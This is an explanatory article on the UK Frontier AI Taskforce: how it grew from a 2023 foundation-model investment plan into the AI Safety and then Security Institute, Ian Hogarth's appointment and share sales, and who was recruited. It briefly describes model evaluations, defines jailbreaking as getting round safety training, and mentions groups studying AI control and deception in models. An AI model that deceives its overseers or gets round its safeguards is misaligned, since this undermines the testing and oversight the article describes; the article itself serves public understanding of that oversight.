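# How the UK Frontier AI Taskforce brought AI researchers into government in 2023, and what became of it

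## What was the Frontier AI Taskforce, and why was it set up?

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a small British government unit that hired AI researchers in 2023 to test the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. It had that name for only eight weeks. The unit began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the summer of 2026.

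Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 these were mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The unit's first name used an older and broader term, "foundation model", which covers any model that is trained on a very large body of data and can be adapted to many tasks.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Testers may check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it can carry out a long series of actions unaided. They may also try to jailbreak it, which means getting round the safety training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Tests often use harmless subjects in place of dangerous ones. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment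 in AI Safety* (2025) that testers can ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives detailed laboratory advice about it could do the same for a dangerous one.

The prime minister appoints the ministers who lead a British government department. They are politicians, and the most senior is usually called the Secretary of State. Civil servants do the department's work and normally stay when the government changes. The Permanent Secretary heads the civil servants and, as Accounting Officer, answers to Parliament for the department's spending. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a "start-up inside government" but placed itself within this structure. DSIT's Permanent Secretary was its Accounting Officer, DSIT's ministers answered for it in Parliament, and the Treasury controlled its spending as it did the rest of the department's. Its chair reported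 to both the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State. No Act of Parliament created the Taskforce or gave it powers, so ministers could start it quickly, and later ministers could rename, move or close it just as easily.

### The first plan: national capability

The idea of a taskforce grew out of a worry that Britain would fall behind in AI. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government, sent ministers a memo urging them to build national capability in large language models. Adrian Joseph, a member of the council and BT's chief data and AI officer, told MPs early in 2023 that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and should make its own national investment in such models, as Tech Monitor reported. In March the government promised a taskforce of government and industry experts in its *Integrated Review Refresh*, a paper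 on foreign and security policy. The taskforce would advance "sovereign capability" in foundation models, meaning capability under the country's own control, and advise ministers directly. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had created DSIT only weeks earlier from parts of the former business and culture departments.

Later that month ministers set out how they meant to regulate AI, and the answer was lightly. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy), the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that the government did not at first intend to legislate, because rushing could place undue burdens on businesses. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles within their own fields:

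- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Ministers expected to later give regulators a legal duty to have regard to these principles, but only if monitoring showed a need for one. The framework was designed to cover uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Donelan gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice.

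On 24 April 2023, Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million in start-up funding for the new Foundation Model Taskforce in a UK government press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. This was on top of about £900 million already promised for computing power. The Taskforce was originally meant to invest the £100 million in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", not to spend it on testing dangerous models. Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. The examples were faster diagnosis in hospitals and less paperwork for teachers.

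The April plan did include safety. Donelan called the safety and reliability of these systems the greatest capability the country could develop, and said the Taskforce would put it first, but her reason was that the public and businesses needed to trust AI before they would adopt it. *The UK foundation models opportunity* (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023), an AI Council briefing from the same month, also combined testing with other aims. It listed seven functions for a national capability. The first was a "proving ground" for rigorous tests of what models can and cannot do, and the other six included economic growth, adoption in public services, open research and national security.

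The April press release does not support some later accounts, which say the body announced that month was created to take forward AI safety research. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*, from September 2023, is one example.

### The turn towards safety

The change came within about four weeks. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then the three leading developers, at Downing Street. Chloe Smith, standing in as Technology Secretary during Donelan's maternity leave, joined them. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the joint statement issued that day, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The companies agreed to work closely with the Taskforce. The statement still reflected the older purpose, tying that cooperation to better public services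 before adding that the Taskforce would advance approaches to AI safety.

TIME later reported, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, that Sunak surprised the visitors by turning to the risks after some polite talk about economic opportunity. He wanted to know why they had signed a declaration that put AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published that declaration on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Downing Street may have seen it early, or TIME's sources may have confused two conversations. Either way, the substance of their account fits what Sunak said in public soon afterwards.

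On 12 June, Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, told an audience of technology companies that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". He described the £100 million, which he and Donelan had announced in April for infrastructure and procurement, as money for safety research, and said that Britain was dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government. He also announced that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models, and that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety later that year. Six days later, ministers named the unit's chair in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* and made safety research "a key focus" for the months before the summit.

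The taskforce kept its wider remit at first. The UK government's staff biography *Nate Burnikell* says he was "Head of Safety" in the Foundation Model Taskforce, which implies the unit also had other work. The unit's new name in September confirmed the narrower focus. The progress report gave the risks of frontier systems as the reason for the change and described the mission as building a research team that could evaluate those risks.

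Sunak drove the shift and tied it to an event with a fixed date. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, advised on the Taskforce's development until it had a chair. A 2024 TIME profile credited him with helping to design it. He reasoned that governments had themselves built earlier technologies with this scale of risk, such as nuclear weapons, and so had seen their progress from the inside. But private companies were building frontier AI, and governments had no established way of talking to them. Donelan had earlier recruited an AI researcher.

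### One researcher among 1,500 civil servants

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher with three years of experience, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's progress report. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a PhD to join in April. According to *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, a biographical page from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Rajkumar had been a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco, then an AI researcher at Mila, the Montréal institute, and then a doctoral student at Cambridge.

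His post was Senior Policy Adviser to the Secretary of State, so the only person in DSIT who had done frontier research was there to advise on policy, and the department effectively had nobody to test a model. In that role he helped create the institute, the summit and a programme to build public supercomputers. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that he left in August 2024, and that Clifford said then that few people deserved more credit for Britain's progress in what he called "state capacity in AI". UKTN put his service in DSIT and its predecessor at two years, which would mean he started in the summer of 2022, but the progress report gives April 2023. He may have advised the earlier department before taking the DSIT post, but that is a guess.

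Hogarth mentioned the lone researcher again in May 2024, in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), but left out the figure of 1,500. The count warrants a little caution because it covers one young department, most of whose staff had no reason to be AI researchers, and excludes the intelligence agencies and the data science team at Downing Street. It also comes from Hogarth, who was arguing for hiring more researchers. Still, DSIT was responsible for AI policy, and by this count it had only one person with first-hand knowledge of how frontier models work.

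### Why a team inside the state?

As AI systems improve at writing software or modelling biology, they may also become more useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Frontier AI Taskforce's central argument was that "a neutral third party" must test for these risks, since otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". A company that has spent heavily on a model has a commercial reason to release it whatever the tests find. Ministers went on using the phrase about homework, which appeared in November in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

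This alone is an argument for outside testing, which civil servants don't have to do. ARC Evals, an American non-profit, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems before release. The unit's supporters gave two further reasons for government to do the work. The first was competence. The progress report quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as saying that nobody in government could get AI oversight right, and said this had to change if society was to cope with the pace of change. A government that cannot examine a model has to rely on other people's claims about what the model can do. The second reason was legitimacy. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, told TIME that decisions about the technology should rest with a body "genuinely representing people", and that only governments really qualify.

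The government was not entirely "neutral", though. In the speech where he presented the £100 million as safety money, Sunak also urged technology founders to build their companies in Britain. The government was more independent of AI companies than their own staff were, but it still had reason to care what the companies thought of it because it wanted to attract them.

When they set up the Taskforce in 2023, ministers had already chosen to rely on existing regulators for AI. BBC News' *UK rules out new AI regulator* named the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority among the bodies that would work out their own approaches, under existing laws and with no new powers. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned of "significant gaps". The gap most relevant to the Taskforce arose because the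 framework was built around uses of AI. A medicines regulator could judge a diagnostic tool, but no regulator had the job of checking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, a risk that exists before anyone has put the model to a particular use. The Taskforce partly filled that gap without a new law, which probably made it attractive to a government that had just decided against legislating.

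The day after Sunak's speech, the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague proposed the most ambitious alternative to the Taskforce, a national laboratory called Sentinel. In *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), they wanted it to test and learn to control advanced AI, loosely on the model of the physics laboratory Cern. Times Higher Education reported that they would have wound down the functions of the Alan Turing Institute, the existing national institute for AI, because they thought it had not kept Britain at the cutting edge. Sentinel had much the same purpose as the Taskforce but would have been far larger, and a new laboratory could hardly have been running by November. A unit inside DSIT could start at once, but it had to work within civil service rules on hiring and pay.

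The Taskforce drew on universities, contractors and non-profits. It brought in academics from Oxford and Cambridge and signed up ARC Evals and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits as partners. Ministers could also have left the work entirely to outside groups like these, but the Taskforce gave the government its own team, which could run tests and judge tests run by others.

### The unit's names

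The unit has had four names, and a note on the AI Safety Institute's website dates the most recent change to 14 February 2025. In July 2026, Andy Burnham's government abolished DSIT, the department that housed the unit, as Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* describes. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute passes to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. In the same announcement, the government created a separate "AI Taskforce" in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, best called the 2026 AI Taskforce to distinguish it from the 2023 one.

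| From | Official name | Department | Short name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | DSIT | the Taskforce |
| 7 September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | DSIT | the Taskforce |
| 2 November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | DSIT | the institute, or AISI |
| 14 February 2025 | AI Security Institute | DSIT | the institute, or AISI |
| 22 July 2026 (move announced) | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | the institute, or AISI |

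## Why was an outside investor put in charge, and what could he do?

Ian Hogarth came to the Taskforce from business, not from politics or the civil service. He co-founded Songkick, a concert-finding service that Warner Music bought in 2017, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023). He later founded Plural, a venture capital fund. Since 2018 he had also co-written the annual *State of AI* report, which tracks progress in the field.

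In April 2023 Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) highlighted his central fear, that such AI could be a force "beyond our control or understanding" and make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Hogarth disclosed that he was a small shareholder in Anthropic. He credited the company with having 42 per cent of its team working on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) in 2021, but thought it was "locked in the same race" as OpenAI and DeepMind. He said he would no longer invest in companies that added to the race. He wanted significant regulation and a plan to turn the leading developers into one body like Cern, and he urged governments to question the developers' leaders under oath.

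Ministers appointed him two months later, a surprising choice for a government that had just decided against new AI laws. Their announcement cited his "strong commercial experience and connections across the AI sector" and did not mention the essay.

Those connections mattered because much of the expertise was in start-ups. Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023 that leading researchers such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had left universities for start-ups over the previous decade, because start-ups could raise the large sums needed to build big models (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A government that wanted to hire such people, or to see their models, needed someone they would listen to. An investor in the field was an obvious candidate, though he was also likely to own shares in the companies he would have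 to examine.

### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

Ministers said they were copying the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, chaired it that year without pay and reported directly to the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson. Her team ordered several vaccines before trials had shown which worked, and in December 2020 Britain became the first Western country to begin mass vaccination. The government promised Hogarth's unit "the same agility and delegated authority". Tech Monitor described this as authority to make decisions, invest and suggest policy faster than government otherwise could.

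Both chairs were investors who knew an industry that officials did not know well. They worked unpaid, had direct access to the Prime Minister and faced a deadline that everyone understood.

But Bingham was a customer with billions of pounds to spend, and drug companies wanted her orders. Hogarth had £100 million and mainly wanted AI companies to let the state look for faults in their products, which they had promised to do but were not legally required to. Bingham could also rely on clinical trials and an independent medicines regulator to establish whether a vaccine worked. No comparable test existed for whether an AI model was dangerous, so the Taskforce had to develop its own. And while a vaccine programme can largely finish its work, AI companies keep releasing new models. Bingham left after about seven months, whereas Hogarth was still chair more than three years after his appointment.

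The pandemic also showed that appointing a business figure with the Prime Minister's backing did not guarantee success. Ministers had directly appointed Dido Harding, a former telecoms executive, to run NHS Test and Trace, which drew heavy criticism for its cost and results. As Baroness Harding, she sat on the Lords committee that questioned Hogarth, and told him, "I have been in your shoes". Ministers have nevertheless kept returning to the model. In July 2026 they made Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, chair of the 2026 AI Taskforce, as Saran reported in *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (2026).

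### What the post allowed

Hogarth held a direct ministerial appointment, meaning a minister chose him without the open competition used for civil servants. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024), the official register of his business interests, describes him as an appointee of the Secretary of State. The main advantage of appointing him this way was speed. The register's February 2025 update dates his first term from 12 June 2023, the day of Sunak's London Tech Week speech, although another passage gives 14 June.

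That first term lasted 18 months, until 11 December 2024. By then Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government, and the new ministers kept him on for almost another year, until 9 December 2025. DSIT lists that period as two terms, one before and one after the institute was renamed in February 2025.

Hogarth told the Lords that his core instruction was to report to Sunak and the Technology Secretary and to "rapidly build out a research team" that could help the government decide on guardrails for AI. Reporting to Sunak probably helped him more than any formal power did, because officials in other departments would have known that he could appeal to Downing Street if they refused him.

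The role of chair did not give him control of the money. As Accounting Officer, DSIT's Permanent Secretary, Sarah Munby, had to satisfy herself that the Taskforce's spending was lawful, proper and good value. If an Accounting Officer objects to a payment on those grounds, only a minister, not a taskforce's chair, can order it to go ahead, and the order must be in writing.

If Hogarth wanted to pay a security firm to test a model, he could find the firm, persuade it to take part and argue for the contract. But DSIT had to make the purchase under its ordinary rules, Munby had to be able to defend it to Parliament, and the Treasury could delay it if the contract needed its approval. If Hogarth owned shares in the firm, he had to stay out of the decision.

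This makes it hard to tell what the promised "delegated authority" covered. Neither the June announcement nor the September progress report specified a sum Hogarth could approve or a decision he could make alone. The Taskforce wrote in the September report that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". Hogarth seems to have had the authority to start work and move it forward, while other people approved it.

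He could still recruit researchers and bring together people who rarely met. On the day of the announcement, he appealed on Twitter for AI specialists and safety researchers anywhere in the world to get in touch. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *UK Foundation Model Task Force* (2023), repeated the appeal and linked to a simple online form. Government departments do not usually recruit like this, and someone from outside the field could hardly have drawn the same response. The Taskforce's advisory board, for example, included both Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

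Hogarth also spoke more freely than a civil servant, who normally speaks for ministers. He told the Lords that if he had to choose, he would call AI underhyped, because people don't intuitively think in terms of exponential growth. He wrote the progress report in the first person and joked in it that he was still learning to speak "civil service".

He had a large say in the Taskforce's priorities. When Baroness Harding asked whether it was there only to reduce risks, he said it was not, but that "we have chosen to prioritise the national security risks up front". Better public services, the original purpose of the £100 million, would come later. He gave the committee a less clear answer about how he would spend the money. He said it would go primarily on recruiting researchers, but when Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, asked whether it was all going on salaries, he replied that he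 was only describing the first 11 weeks.

Another witness, Neil Lawrence, was a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had served on the AI Council. He told the committee that a central team set apart from the rest of an organisation can absorb deep technical knowledge quickly but "really struggles to distribute that expertise". At Amazon, by contrast, he had seen machine learning specialists work closely with the teams whose problems they were trying to solve. Hogarth's post was suited to getting experts into government fast, but it gave him no authority over the departments that would have to use what they learned.

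### A career official as director

Much of the second job fell to Ollie Ilott, a civil servant whom the Taskforce announced as its director in September 2023. He came from Downing Street, where he was Deputy Principal Private Secretary and ran the office that handled domestic policy for the Prime Minister. He had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. According to DSIT's official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, he had also worked on Brexit and, before joining the civil service, been a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank.

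None of this experience was in AI, but Ilott knew how to get a decision through Whitehall and whom to ask. As a civil servant, he could also run a team inside the department, which a part-time, unpaid chair could not. Hogarth praised his "General Groves" energy, after the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project while Robert Oppenheimer led its scientists. The comparison roughly fits how the two men divided the work. Hogarth brought in the experts and the companies, and Ilott made the unit work as part of the state. Ministers evidently valued him, since Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that they chose him to lead the 2026 AI Taskforce's staff.

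### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth told the Lords that his main worry about taking the post was his investments. At the start, he and Munby went through each one and decided which fell within the Taskforce's scope. The government had already said in its June announcement that he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. DSIT later named four companies in scope, and Hogarth sold his shares in three. He also sold his stake in a fifth company, Faculty, which DSIT had judged out of scope.

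| Company | Business | In scope? | What happened to his shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Develops the Claude models | Yes | Sold |
| Conjecture | AI safety start-up in London | Yes | Sold |
| Lakera | Security tools for AI applications | Yes | Sold |
| Stability AI | Develops image and language models | Yes | Kept, with no personal gain allowed |
| Faculty | AI services for businesses and government | No | Sold |

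The sales used June 2023 prices, regardless of what the shares were worth when each sale went through. Shares in private companies have no open market, so selling them can take months, and Hogarth's work as chair could have affected the companies' value during that time. If a stake was worth £100,000 when he started and £300,000 when he sold it, he would receive £100,000. He therefore had nothing to gain from delaying a sale or helping a company. Taken literally, the rule would also have protected him if the price had fallen. But AI companies, Anthropic above all, rose enormously in value over the next few years, so selling probably cost him a lot. He told the Lords there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then giving up valuable shares.

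Stability AI was the exception. DSIT said only that Hogarth had "made arrangements" not to profit personally from his shares. It did not explain why he had not sold them or where any profit would go. He may have been unable to find a buyer, or the company may have restricted sales, but both are guesses. At the Lords hearing he sat on the same panel as Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, who told the committee that the company particularly welcomed Hogarth's appointment. Hogarth named no companies when Stowell later asked about his conflicts.

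After the sales, Hogarth could not take part in purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, or share non-public information from the post with his outside interests.

He also remained a general partner at Plural, but agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. DSIT made an exception for cases where he was only a minority, passive investor in a collective fund. He chaired Phasecraft, a quantum software company, and was a director of several others. Two of these had an obvious connection to AI: Unitary, which uses it to moderate online content, and Oriole Networks, which develops optical networking for AI data centres. DSIT did not list either among the companies in scope.

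### The dispute over publication

At the September hearing, Stowell thanked Hogarth for leaving industry to take on a public role, and said conflicts of interest were inevitable in such a post and had to be managed. But she asked in particular about Plural, which was still investing in new technology, and suggested that DSIT publish the steps it had taken, to protect him "as much as anybody else". Hogarth welcomed the scrutiny but thought there was a case for waiting until the sales were complete. Stowell wrote to Munby ten days later (Communications and Digital Committee, *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby*, 2023).

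In a reply of 19 October, Munby (2023) confirmed that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but refused to publish it, calling it commercially sensitive. She instead gave the committee a summary that named no companies, and offered to meet Stowell to discuss it. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, so the work was apparently unfinished four months after Hogarth's appointment and two weeks before the summit.

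That same month, the campaign group The Citizens made the accusation that Stowell had wanted to prevent. Its *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) called the Taskforce's membership "riddled with conflicts of interest to Big Tech and government". DSIT first published Hogarth's register on 18 October 2024, 16 months after he started and almost exactly a year after Munby's refusal.

### Did the measures meet the objection?

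The safeguards mostly kept Hogarth from profiting from his role. He sold his shares in Anthropic, the only one of the four companies that was among the three leading developers, and using the June 2023 price removed the most obvious temptation. It also counts in his favour that he had disclosed his Anthropic holding in a national newspaper, and criticised the company there, before ministers appointed him. The Stability AI arrangement is harder to judge because DSIT has published so little about it.

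Inside information is a harder problem. The chair of a body that tests unreleased models may learn what they can do before the market does, which would be useful to almost any technology investor. A forthcoming model that is much better at writing software, for instance, could change the prospects of dozens of start-ups that do not build foundation models. Hogarth promised not to pass on such information, and nothing in the published record suggests that he did. But he could not forget it when he went back to work at Plural, and the rule that kept him out of Plural's decisions covered only companies directly in scope. For decisions about other companies, the public had to rely on his honesty and on checks inside DSIT that it could not see.

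Ministers could have avoided this by requiring Hogarth to step back from Plural while he was chair. But he might then have turned down the unpaid post, and someone with no stake in the industry would probably have had fewer of the contacts ministers wanted. This is a reasonable defence of the appointment, but it does little to justify the secrecy. DSIT eventually published a list of companies and rules, and could have done so much earlier even if Munby could not release the full agreement. The limits of recusal came up again after Matt Clifford took a job at Anthropic while chairing a public research agency. In 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers whether any conflict was too serious for recusal.

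### The chair since December 2025

Hogarth's last listed term ended on 9 December 2025, and DSIT had not updated the register by January 2026. He appears to have stayed in the post, because the AI Security Institute still called him "our Chair" on its website in November 2026. The same text names Jade Leung as vice-chair, and the government announced her appointment only on 23 September 2026, so the text is not left over from 2025. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), did not mention a new chair.

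The length and terms of his current appointment are less clear, as is the minister he now reports to. In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) described DSIT as "now scrapped", but the institute's website still placed the institute within that department afterwards.

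## Who joined, from where, and how quickly?

Hogarth and Nitarshan Rajkumar, until then DSIT's only frontier AI researcher, began recruiting in July 2023. One person they approached said they might get some good people, but doubted they would ever attract someone like Geoffrey Irving, a leading safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Hogarth (2024) told this story in *AI Safety Institute* that February, when he announced that Irving was joining.

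That was the third of the four progress reports Hogarth wrote in the unit's first year. In them, he named eight people besides Rajkumar who came to do or lead research.

| Name | Employer | Announced | Work for the unit | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | September 2023 | Research director | Kept his Oxford post |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | September 2023 | Helped to plan the research | Temporary; back in academia by February 2024 |
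| Divya Siddarth | Collective Intelligence Project | September 2023 | Tests of models' social effects | Secondment |
| Saffron Huang | Collective Intelligence Project | September 2023 | Tests of models' social effects | Secondment |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | October 2023 | Chief technology officer by May 2024 | Left OpenAI |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence | October 2023 | Safety infrastructure and effects on society | Apparently kept her post; role ended by February 2024 |
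| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | February 2024 | Research director | Left Google DeepMind |
| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford | February 2024 | Research director for societal impacts | Still leads his Oxford laboratory |

The four people named in September could all start without resigning from another job. Gal ran a machine learning group at Oxford and remained an associate professor there. Krueger, who worked on deep learning and alignment, came to help plan the research before the November summit. He had probably kept his Cambridge post, because Hogarth called him an assistant professor when Krueger left. Siddarth and Huang came on secondment, a temporary loan from their employer. They had co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways of governing technology.

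This partly explains how the Frontier AI Taskforce could present a research team after 11 weeks. A university can share a professor and a small non-profit can lend two people fairly quickly, whereas a senior employee of an AI company has to give up a career there. But people who came on these terms could also leave quickly. Krueger, for example, went back to academia and advocacy after about six months.

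Chowdhury stayed for even less time. The Frontier AI Taskforce announced her arrival at the end of October and described her as the current chief executive of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems. She had led a team on the ethics of machine learning at Twitter, and that summer she had helped run a large public event where people tried to make chatbots misbehave. In a report in early February, Hogarth wrote that he and Chowdhury had agreed to find other ways of working together, partly so she could focus on her other projects. He called her a research director in the report, a title he had not used for her in October.

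Leung and Irving made a bigger commitment. Perrigo (2024) reported in *Jade Leung*, for TIME, that Leung quit OpenAI in October 2023 and took a large pay cut to become the AI Safety Institute's chief technology officer, but the institute did not announce her appointment until May 2024. Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He is best known for "debate", a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers too hard to check alone.

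By May 2024, Irving, Gal, Summerfield and Leung made up the research leadership. Two had come from AI companies and two from Oxford. Of the four, only Summerfield and Leung were still listed among the leaders on the AI Security Institute's website in November 2026. Leung had given up her full-time role that September to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office.

### How many came from AI companies?

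According to Hogarth's reports, the recruits came from more mixed backgrounds than many accounts suggest. People often describe them as researchers from frontier AI companies, and Michelle Donelan encouraged this impression in December 2023 when she told MPs that the government had brought in "a huge range of experts" from industry (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

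Of the eight people he named, only Leung and Irving left jobs at leading AI companies. Leung's job at OpenAI was also in governance, covering regulation, international agreements and safety procedures for future models. Irving was therefore the only one who came straight from technical research at a frontier company, and he arrived almost eight months after Hogarth's appointment.

Most of the researchers were not famous enough for Hogarth to name, and it is harder to say where they came from. In September 2023 he wrote that the team included people "with experience from" five organisations:

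- DeepMind, Google's AI company
- Microsoft, which had its own researchers and was OpenAI's main investor
- Redwood Research, a non-profit in California that studies how to keep AI systems under control
- the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the May 2023 declaration on extinction risk
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley

Only two of the five organisations are companies, and of those only DeepMind was among the three developers that had promised access to their models. The other three organisations are devoted to AI safety. The list does not show how many people came from each organisation, and "experience from" could cover a former job or even an internship.

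Counting only the last employer, however, understates the links with companies. Summerfield came from Oxford but had started collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. Some of the institute's later leaders also came from companies. Pawan Mudigonda, a research director in 2026, came from Google DeepMind, where he was on the team behind AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve algorithms. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute told potential applicants that its senior staff included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

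The Taskforce's first research team probably came more from universities and safety non-profits than from AI companies, although a few of its most senior people had built their careers in those companies. The Taskforce persuaded some people to leave frontier companies for government, but in 2023 it mostly recruited people who had never worked for one or had already left.

### Advisers and partners

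Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, two of the best-known people connected with the Taskforce, sat on its advisory board but never worked for it as researchers. The board had seven members when Hogarth announced it in September 2023.

| Adviser | Main post at the time |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit |
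| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ |
| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | GP and former chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the Prime Minister's joint representative for the summit |

Bengio and Christiano were the only AI researchers on the board. Christiano had run the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. Three other members held senior national security posts, which suggests the board was partly meant to connect the new unit with the intelligence agencies. Clifford linked the unit to the team preparing the summit.

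The board formed as the AI Council, an older source of advice, was coming to an end. The council members' terms had expired by October 2023, according to *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (Scully, 2023), a minister's written answer to Parliament. The new board was smaller than the council and had much closer ties to the security services.

Ministers sometimes blurred the difference between advisers and staff. At the December hearing, the Labour MP Rebecca Long Bailey asked when the institute would have a management team. Donelan named Hogarth, then mentioned Bengio and Keast-Butler from the advisory board, and said that "they" had already evaluated models. Donelan presumably meant the institute's researchers, but an MP who did not know the organisation could easily have concluded that Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Keast-Butler, the head of GCHQ, were helping to run it.

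A third group contributed to the Taskforce's work as employees of partner organisations, without joining its staff. Hogarth listed 11 partners by the end of October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024. They included the research institute RAND, the British company Faculty and the non-profit Apollo Research, which looks for signs of deception in AI models. Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits, another partner, led the joint work on cyber risks. She had earlier worked at OpenAI, leading the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code.

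Staff and partners overlapped a little. Members of the research team had worked at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which were both partners, and Siddarth and Huang belonged to a partner organisation while on secondment. Hogarth wrote in October that "our research team and partners" had published hundreds of papers at leading conferences, a total that does not separate the work of the government's own researchers from that of the partners.

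### Counting years of experience

Hogarth preferred to measure progress by his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. He introduced this measure tentatively in September 2023 ("If this is our metric"). In October he wrote that the Taskforce had said it would hold itself accountable by this total. In February he called it "our core KPI" (key performance indicator), but he gave no total in May.

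| Date | Total years of frontier experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 | No figure |
| October 2023 | 150 | 14 |
| January to February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | No figure | Over 30 |
| End of 2024 | No figure | Target of 50 to 60 |
| Mid-2026 | No figure | Over 100 |

The figure of 14 comes from a minister's written answer, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces without a date. The answer probably dates from October 2023. The minister used the name Frontier AI Taskforce, which suggests the autumn of that year.

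Counting years of experience made some sense, because the total rises most when experienced people join, and Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join was the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced. A headcount would give Irving and a recent graduate the same weight. The total also shows that the Taskforce's expertise really grew. It started with one researcher who had three years' experience, and even a generous count could not have reached 150 years without several experienced recruits.

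But Hogarth did not explain in any of the reports what counted as a year of frontier experience, and the figures are difficult to reconcile. If the 14 researchers had 150 years between them, they averaged nearly 11 years each, more than the eight years Hogarth gave for Irving's career in machine learning. The average researcher would have had to start in about 2012, when modern deep learning was only beginning to attract wide attention and about six years before OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018.

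More researchers may have arrived between the minister's answer and Hogarth's report on 30 October, or Hogarth may have included part-time academics and people on secondment whom the minister left out. He may also have counted any machine learning research as frontier experience. The February figures, at about seven years each, are more plausible, but they still reach back to before the first GPT model. The total therefore probably included a good deal of general machine learning research, which is useful but not the same as work on the most advanced models.

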